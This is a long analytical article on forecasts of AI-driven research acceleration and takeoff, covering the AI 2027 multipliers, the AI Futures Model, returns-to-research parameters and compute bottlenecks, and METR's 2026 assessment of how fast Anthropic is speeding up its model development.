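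Research taste is also their answer to the argument that any task AI can't speed up must limit the whole process. If running experiments takes 10% of researchers' time and never gets faster, the usual calculation caps the overall speed-up at tenfold. But an AI that chose experiments 20 times as informative could still make progress 20 times faster, because it would need far fewer of them.

### Working through the calculation

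The multiplier doesn't stay at 5 until the superhuman AI researcher arrives and then jump to 25, since AI improves along the way. A simplified version of the calculation has the multiplier rise by equal proportions for equal shares of the work, so that halfway from 5 to 25 it is about 11. The time for each small piece of work is its length in human-only years divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up all the pieces gives:

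time = H / ln(m2/m1) × (1/m1 − 1/m2)

Here H is the human-only time in years, m1 and m2 are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. With the median estimates, the three gaps take:

- SC to SAR: 4 / ln 5 × (1/5 − 1/25) = 0.40 years, or nearly 5 months
- SAR to SIAR: 19 / ln 10 × (1/25 − 1/250) = 0.30 years, or about 3.5 months
- SIAR to ASI: 95 / ln 8 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) = 0.16 years, or about 2 months.

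The total is 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The gaps get shorter even though the work grows from 4 human years to 95, because the multiplier grows faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate many possible histories with different human-only times, rather than using a single number for each gap, and report medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first median is lower than in the simplified version because they allow for a 15% chance that the gap doesn't exist, which reduces the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years.

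They confirm in a footnote to their forecast that they interpolate the multipliers exponentially. Their results suggest that the multiplier depends on how much of the work is complete, as in the formula. If it instead grew at a steady rate in calendar time, the last two gaps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, which doesn't match their results.

The simulated medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after March 2027. The totals differ because the distributions are skewed. Each gap has a small chance of taking many years, and one very slow gap can delay superintelligence however quickly the others go.

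All the uncertainty in these dates comes from the human-only times, because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept the multipliers fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in every simulation. They acknowledge that they did this for lack of time. The published intervals, though wide, are therefore narrower than the model's own assumptions imply.

They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters expected the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second one year. They thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for the second gap, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they must have expected much less help from AI, with an average multiplier of roughly 12 rather than 63.

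### What happens if the estimates are wrong

The next table uses the simplified formula to show what happens when one multiplier is half as large as Kokotajlo and Lifland think. Times are in years.

| Change | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 (10 months) |
| SC multiplier 2.5 instead of 5 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.08 (13 months) |
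| SAR multiplier 12.5 instead of 25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.17 (14 months) |
| SIAR multiplier 125 instead of 250 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.03 (12 months) |
| ASI multiplier 1,000 instead of 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.90 (11 months) |
| All four halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.71 (21 months) |

The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier matters most, because it affects both the gap before that milestone and the gap after it. The largest multiplier, 2,000, hardly matters, because halving it adds only about two weeks.

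Errors in the human-only times can change the total much more than errors in the multipliers. A factor-of-two error in every multiplier still leaves the takeoff under two years. But suppose people need 10 years rather than 5 to get AI from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. The second gap then takes 60 human years and the third about 560. Even if the first gap stays the same, the total rises from 10 months to about two years and three months.

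### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this method. It simulates the research process itself, so it doesn't need an estimate of how long people would take to build a superintelligence. The project starts the simulation in the 2010s so that it can fit parts of the model to past progress. The main inputs are the growth of a lab's computing power and staff, trends in time horizons, and estimates of research taste. The model uses these to calculate how quickly AI improves and when it reaches each milestone.

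It has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace all the company's human coders without slowing its work, assuming those coders had no AI help. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, because it doesn't require 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. To estimate when the AC will arrive, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed what time horizon an AC would need. They then adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. They argue that doublings must eventually get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.

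Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) found that this last adjustment, which changes a single parameter, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Stage two runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which in this model needs to match the best human researcher's taste but doesn't need the thirtyfold speed and numbers. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but the supply of chips limits how many. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster in the model. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it doesn't run into the same limit. The model averages taste across the company's researchers, with AI replacing the people it surpasses. AI therefore improves the average little at first, when it replaces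 only the weakest researchers, and more once its taste is better than most of theirs. An average may understate the importance of the few people who set the direction for everyone else.

Stage three begins when AI does all the research. It ends at the limits of intelligence, passing superintelligence on the way if progress doesn't stall first. The feedback works as follows:

1. Better taste makes the same experiments produce more research.
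2. That research adds to the total stock of knowledge.
3. A larger stock makes the software more efficient, although each improvement needs more research than the last.
4. More efficient software makes a more capable AI, which has better taste.

Two numbers determine whether taste alone can make progress accelerate. M measures how much more research the company gets when its software improves, and β (beta) measures how much more research the next improvement needs. In the median case, a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to produce about 1.8 times as much research, but the next tenfold gain needs a stock of research about 2.1 times as large. Because the research needed grows faster than the research produced, progress from taste alone slows down. In 38% of the group's simulations, it speeds up.

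The old and new models differ on this point mainly because AI's research taste improves at different speeds in each. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability at other tasks. Whether research taste will follow the same pattern is uncertain, and Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody had studied the question publicly. He later raised his estimate slightly after seeing an unpublished evaluation.

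### What the new model corrected

The biggest correction was to the group's earlier model of the time before automated coding. That model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same doubling speeds up software progress less over time. The takeoff forecast didn't make this mistake, because its estimates of how many years humans would need without AI already allowed for the work getting harder.

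The old model also overestimated how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated between present-day AI and the superhuman coder. In total, the model's central date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later. Allowing for diminishing returns and less help from early AI accounted for about two of those years, slower growth in chips and staff for about one, and the need for computing power to run experiments for about one more.

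The most important addition for the takeoff is growth in computing power. In the old calculation, a company that ran out of good software ideas might be stuck for centuries. Now it can keep making progress by adding chips, so very long takeoffs are less likely. Less optimistic estimates of research taste make very short takeoffs less likely too. The median takeoff is longer than before, though the model still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

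With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Labs with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. His own median is two years, and he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The model's median is over three years, so his two-year figure depends on his adjustments as much as on the simulation.

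Kokotajlo trusts the model less for predicting takeoff than for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. In the simulations, takeoffs that start early also tend to be fast, but he doubts this pattern. He suspects that late takeoffs could be extremely fast, because labs would by then have accumulated far more chips than the first successful methods needed.

### A model with eight parameters

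The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see which assumptions most affect the result. Kwa built a version with eight parameters in about 15 hours. He doesn't separate coding from research taste, and he assumes that AI approaches full automation of research without ever reaching it. In his model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so if AI does 90% of tasks, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task.

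The output of research, R, depends on human labour L, computing power C and the fraction f of tasks that AI can do:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) determine how much the company's research output rises with extra labour and extra computing power. If AI does 99% of tasks, labour per remaining task is 100 times higher. With α at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, research output rises only about threefold. This is less than the multiplier of 5 that AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives for automating coding alone, because Kwa's formula gives computing power much more weight than labour.

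Even so, by 2035 most simulations in Kwa's model have software at least 1,000 times more efficient and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. Much of the gain comes from additional chips. Progress could therefore be very fast even without superhuman research taste or the intelligence explosion in stage three. METR doesn't treat the model as a takeoff forecast. Kwa leaves out superhuman research taste, which might make AI research far more efficient after full automation, so the real takeoff could be faster than in his model.

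### Dating the Automated Coder from speed-ups and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group's preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the excess above 1. Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2, expects the excess to double every five months, and guesses that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

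This avoids guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, but it requires measuring uplift accurately. The five-month figure is a compromise. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest about three and a half months, while other researchers Kokotajlo trusts think the true figure is longer. At three and a half months, the wait would be 15 months instead of 21.

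The other alternative is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. A lab that kept its best models for its own research might earn less even as its AI became more capable.

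Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen all the inputs himself, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The two new measures help to estimate when coding will be automated, but not how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

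The August version also simulates the training of new models during takeoff. A better algorithm has no effect until the company trains a model with it, and accounting for this delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also clarified that all their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed pause would not count against the forecast.

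## Whether AI-driven research keeps accelerating

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining research. If the difficulty grew faster instead, automating research would still give a lab a burst of progress, but each further improvement would take longer than the last, and rivals would have more time to catch up.

### The returns parameter

Forecasters compare these two effects using a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computing power. Doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

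Now suppose that AI does all the research and the lab gets no more chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers. But total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since twice as many researchers share that work, the time per doubling changes by a factor of:

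2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives:

| r | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
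| 0.7 | 1.35 | 87 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. A lab would reach that point in about three years at r = 1.2 and 27 years at r = 0.7, though these two values would be hard to tell apart in historical data. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1. At 1.2, it implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so r must eventually fall as software approaches some limit.

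The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, but researchers duplicate some of each other's work and compete for chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in the Forethought research paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this with a second parameter, p. The factor becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their median assumption for p is 0.3, so doubling the AI workforce makes research only 23% faster. Progress still speeds up or slows down depending on r, but more gradually. With p at 0.3, ten doublings take 52 months at r = 1.2 and 93 months at r = 0.7.

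### Estimates of r

Forethought's estimates start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision (AI that interprets images). Epoch compared growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing power needed to train a model, and found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. In March 2025, an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same work to argue that a software intelligence explosion was plausible.

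A figure of 1.4 seems to settle the matter, but it describes human researchers who had more chips every year and mostly wanted cheaper training. Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to fit the case of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| A lab can use more efficient training to make its AI researchers more capable, as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
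| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training run also improves models | 4 |
| The computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever-larger machines, each with its own easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The evidence for these steps is thin. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the AI workforce, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With 1.7, r would have been about 1.0, and with 2.5 it would have been 1.5. If they had left out the work done after the main training run, r would have been about 0.8. Reasonable people could therefore start with the same data and disagree about whether progress accelerates.

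Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of acceleration of about 60%. In the AI Futures Model, the probability is 38% when only AI's research taste improves. If p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about 30 years at the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range and about 3 years at the high end.

A better starting point than computer vision would help. Epoch's preliminary work on language models suggests a somewhat higher r, but Davidson and Houlden considered it too speculative to use.

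### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate a lab that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The lab has a constant supply of chips and never pauses to let people understand what is happening or check that it is safe. Apart from r, the results depend mainly on the initial speed-up and on how far software can improve.

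Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up, a progress multiplier, between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers suggested values from 10 to 28. A simple economic formula gave 15, with faster thinking multiplying progress by 5.5 and greater numbers by 2.8. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

They estimate the limits on software efficiency by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes the brain roughly 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of 10,000. They expect that software could go well beyond this, since people die before they can learn from as much data as their brains could use, and even experts spend at most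 about eight hours a day on their own field. They estimate that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient overall, and they acknowledge that a fair amount of this is guesswork. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings in efficiency needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

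The simulation gives about a 60% chance that the lab makes more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten years of progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think their model gives roughly a 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

The one-year figures depend little on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so a lab that improves only its software needs six years of normal software progress to match three years of total progress. If r were 1 and the limits were far away, an initial speed-up of 6 or more would achieve this in one year. Their distribution puts the chance of such a speed-up at 60%, which matches the full simulation's figure for three years' progress in one. The chance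 of ten years' progress would be 17%, also close to their result.

Acceleration matters more to forecasts over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, and a 10% chance of ten years' progress in the same time. With r fixed at 1, those chances would fall to about 21% and zero. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 should therefore doubt the most extreme forecasts. To rule out several years of progress in one year, they would also need to doubt the initial speed-up.

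### Whether chips would hold research back

Adding more AI researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. How much this slows research depends on how easily they can substitute thinking for computing power, for example by choosing better experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the lab can do. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a lab then gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips. Using the standard formula, its research effort rises:

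- about 2 times if σ is 0.5, and never by more than that, however much labour it adds
- 10 times if σ is 1
- about 35 times if σ is 2.58.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, so a shortage of chips slows research but never puts a ceiling on it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, however good the AI becomes. Software progress could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also have produced an intelligence explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

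They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, on average. Labour and chips therefore look like good substitutes.

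But models also grew, so an experiment on a model nearly as large as the lab's best needs more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu point out that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. When they counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

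The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing at every lab, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at METR and several universities, describes the findings as inconclusive and cites an Epoch estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but they couldn't check this.

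Davidson and Houlden give two reasons to expect a milder bottleneck. First, they argue that growth in computing power hasn't let labs run more large experiments, because the experiments grew too. Software kept improving anyway, which is hard to explain if large experiments are the main limit. Second, they think experiments are much less of a constraint on improvements made after the main training run.

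Another reply is that AI might learn more from small experiments. If a lab can predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their formula but assume that it never improves. If AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions, the shortage of chips would matter less. This argument resembles the one about research taste in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, and neither has much direct evidence.

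A shortage of chips for training could also limit progress, because some algorithms help only when a lab trains a very large model. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the main training run improved efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, a lab with excellent new algorithms but no additional chips would improve quickly until its models were too small to benefit, and then stop. Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this by reducing r from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on OpenAI's finding that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch's data.

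If the software loop is too weak to keep research accelerating, AI could still help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these loops could drive an intelligence explosion even if software alone could not. But they would be slower, and harder for one lab to keep to itself, because they depend on factories and outside suppliers.

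### How strong the feedback is now

Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They multiply three numbers, and if the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

The first number is the return to research, which plays a similar role to r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have tripled each year, so they set the return to 1. The second number is how much a model's capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient. On Epoch's capabilities index (ECI), which they use to measure this, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. The last number is how much a more capable model increases the lab's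 research effort.

When a lab's algorithms become 15% more efficient, its AI improves by one ECI point. Further improvements also become harder to find, so the lab needs 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Progress therefore accelerates only if the extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

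The comparison is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Total research output also rises by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one part of research. For both reasons, the true figure is probably below 9%. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think recent models have added more per point than earlier ones. They therefore conclude that the feedback is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

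Their conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 Epoch estimate of tenfold overall algorithmic progress a year. The next table applies their formula to different assumptions. A strength of 1 is the threshold.

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own values | 0.56 |
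| AI has doubled research productivity, rather than quadrupled it | 0.28 |
| AI has raised research productivity by only 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, and AI has doubled productivity | 0.59 |
| Research resources grow tenfold a year, rather than threefold | 0.27 |

With the higher estimate of algorithmic progress and the fourfold productivity gain, the feedback would already be strong enough to keep research accelerating. But faster growth in research resources would mean the feedback is weaker, because the same progress would have taken more effort. Resources may well be growing faster, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

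The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He calculated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a factor of only about 1.8. Their formula would give a shortfall as large as Naam's if AI had multiplied research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. That assumption isn't extreme, because technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of how far the feedback is from the threshold therefore depend heavily on how much AI is assumed to have raised productivity.

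Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of a better model from older data on how AI performance varies with computing power. These data suggest that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. But extra copies matter only as much as AI labour matters to the lab's research, which the economists measure by AI labour's share of the research budget. If a point is worth 30% more copies, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% it would have to spend the whole budget. Labs don't publish this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase concerns only coding and only computing power, but it shows how quickly the share can change, since it must have started below 1%.

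The work that people still do can also limit the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: the lab gets more AI research from each chip, and fewer tasks are left for people. If each task is necessary, running more copies of an AI that can do only some of them soon stops helping, and progress then depends on how quickly AI learns to do the rest. The paper's model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection that chips are the bottleneck.

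Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of a model's software than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, training will never become more than twice as efficient. Labs might also see rapid progress in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, while AI improves slowly at work that is harder to check. In that case, an acceleration that looked dramatic on a lab's own research benchmarks might add little to the lab's ability to influence politics or run an economy.

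*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improvements to further AI research with the rate at which research gets harder. It calls the result a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process growing. The speed of AI progress doesn't by itself show whether a lab has passed this threshold. A lab could pass it before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with very few cases. Progress could also be very fast while the number is below 1, if the lab keeps buying chips and hiring people.

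Labs could settle some of these disagreements by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could also test the chip bottleneck directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

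## Measurements of research speed-up inside the labs

Until the second half of 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research relied mostly on public benchmark scores and the labs' own surveys. Anthropic then let outside evaluators examine its internal records, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents complete their employees' tasks. The results seem to conflict. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The agents at OpenAI and Google could reliably complete only tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less.

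### Faster people, faster companies and faster-improving models

These figures conflict partly because they measure different things. An individual speed-up is how much more work one person does with AI's help. A company speed-up is how much more research the whole lab produces, which also depends on its chips and on how well its teams work together. Capability growth is how fast the lab's models improve, for instance in points a year on a capabilities index, which depends on computing power as well as research.

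A twelvefold gain in individual researchers' productivity can be consistent with a much smaller change in how fast a lab's models improve. In Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model of AI research, if every researcher becomes 12 times as productive while the number of chips stays the same, the lab's research output rises by a factor of 12^0.25, or about 1.9. This uses a labour exponent of 0.25, which is uncertain. If better software and more computing power each used to account for half of the lab's progress, and software now improves 1.9 times as fast while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the models improve about 1.4 times as fast overall.

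People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a follow-up trial that suggested AI had begun to save developers time. METR couldn't measure the gain well because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most, and this problem gets worse as AI gets more useful.

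Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR suspects its staff were thinking of the gap between perceived and actual productivity, and thinks other people's highest answers are probably too high.

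Counting code avoids self-assessment but has other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be less concise.

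It also matters what "speed-up" means. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a strict interpretation of that figure. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which all its technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. An engineer who writes code four times as fast could easily report "4x" without meaning that all their work had sped up that much.

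### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

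Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

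The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

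The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could understate its progress. The difference between the estimates matters for the forecasts because going from 1 to 1.4 adds less than half as much speed as going from 1 to 1.9.

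METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If that is right, some other source of progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. The next table is based on the assumptions that software accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, the share Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, and that all the acceleration came from software. The last column uses METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

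| METR's estimate of AECI growth, relative to the earlier rate | Implied speed of software progress | Speed from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 4.8 | 4.0 |

On these assumptions, the main estimate corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4, but the data are also consistent with values from just above 1 to about 4. This range would narrow only if AECI kept rising at its new rate for longer, and Anthropic's models are already close to the top score on more and more of the benchmarks.

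METR also considered that AECI might overstate progress at the messier parts of research, business or politics, because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. For a forecast about power over events, this uncertainty matters at least as much as the difference between 1.4 and 1.9, because winning a negotiation or running a factory is harder to grade than solving a coding problem.

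### Models that only Anthropic's staff could use

Released models alone left reasonable doubt about whether the growth rate had changed. Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 AECI points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about one point above the same trend. These results could reflect a one-off jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

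METR's data included three newer models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the extra internal models, and argues that they make the one-off-jump explanation untenable. His claim is slightly too strong given METR's range, but three more high scores make a lasting change more likely.

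METR dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees could start using it, which is better for studying research speed than the public launch date. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores and on what the staff told it.

### The twelvefold productivity reports

In October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the answers very little weight. Employees had answered informal Slack polls by clicking an emoji, and nobody had asked them to work out their answers carefully.

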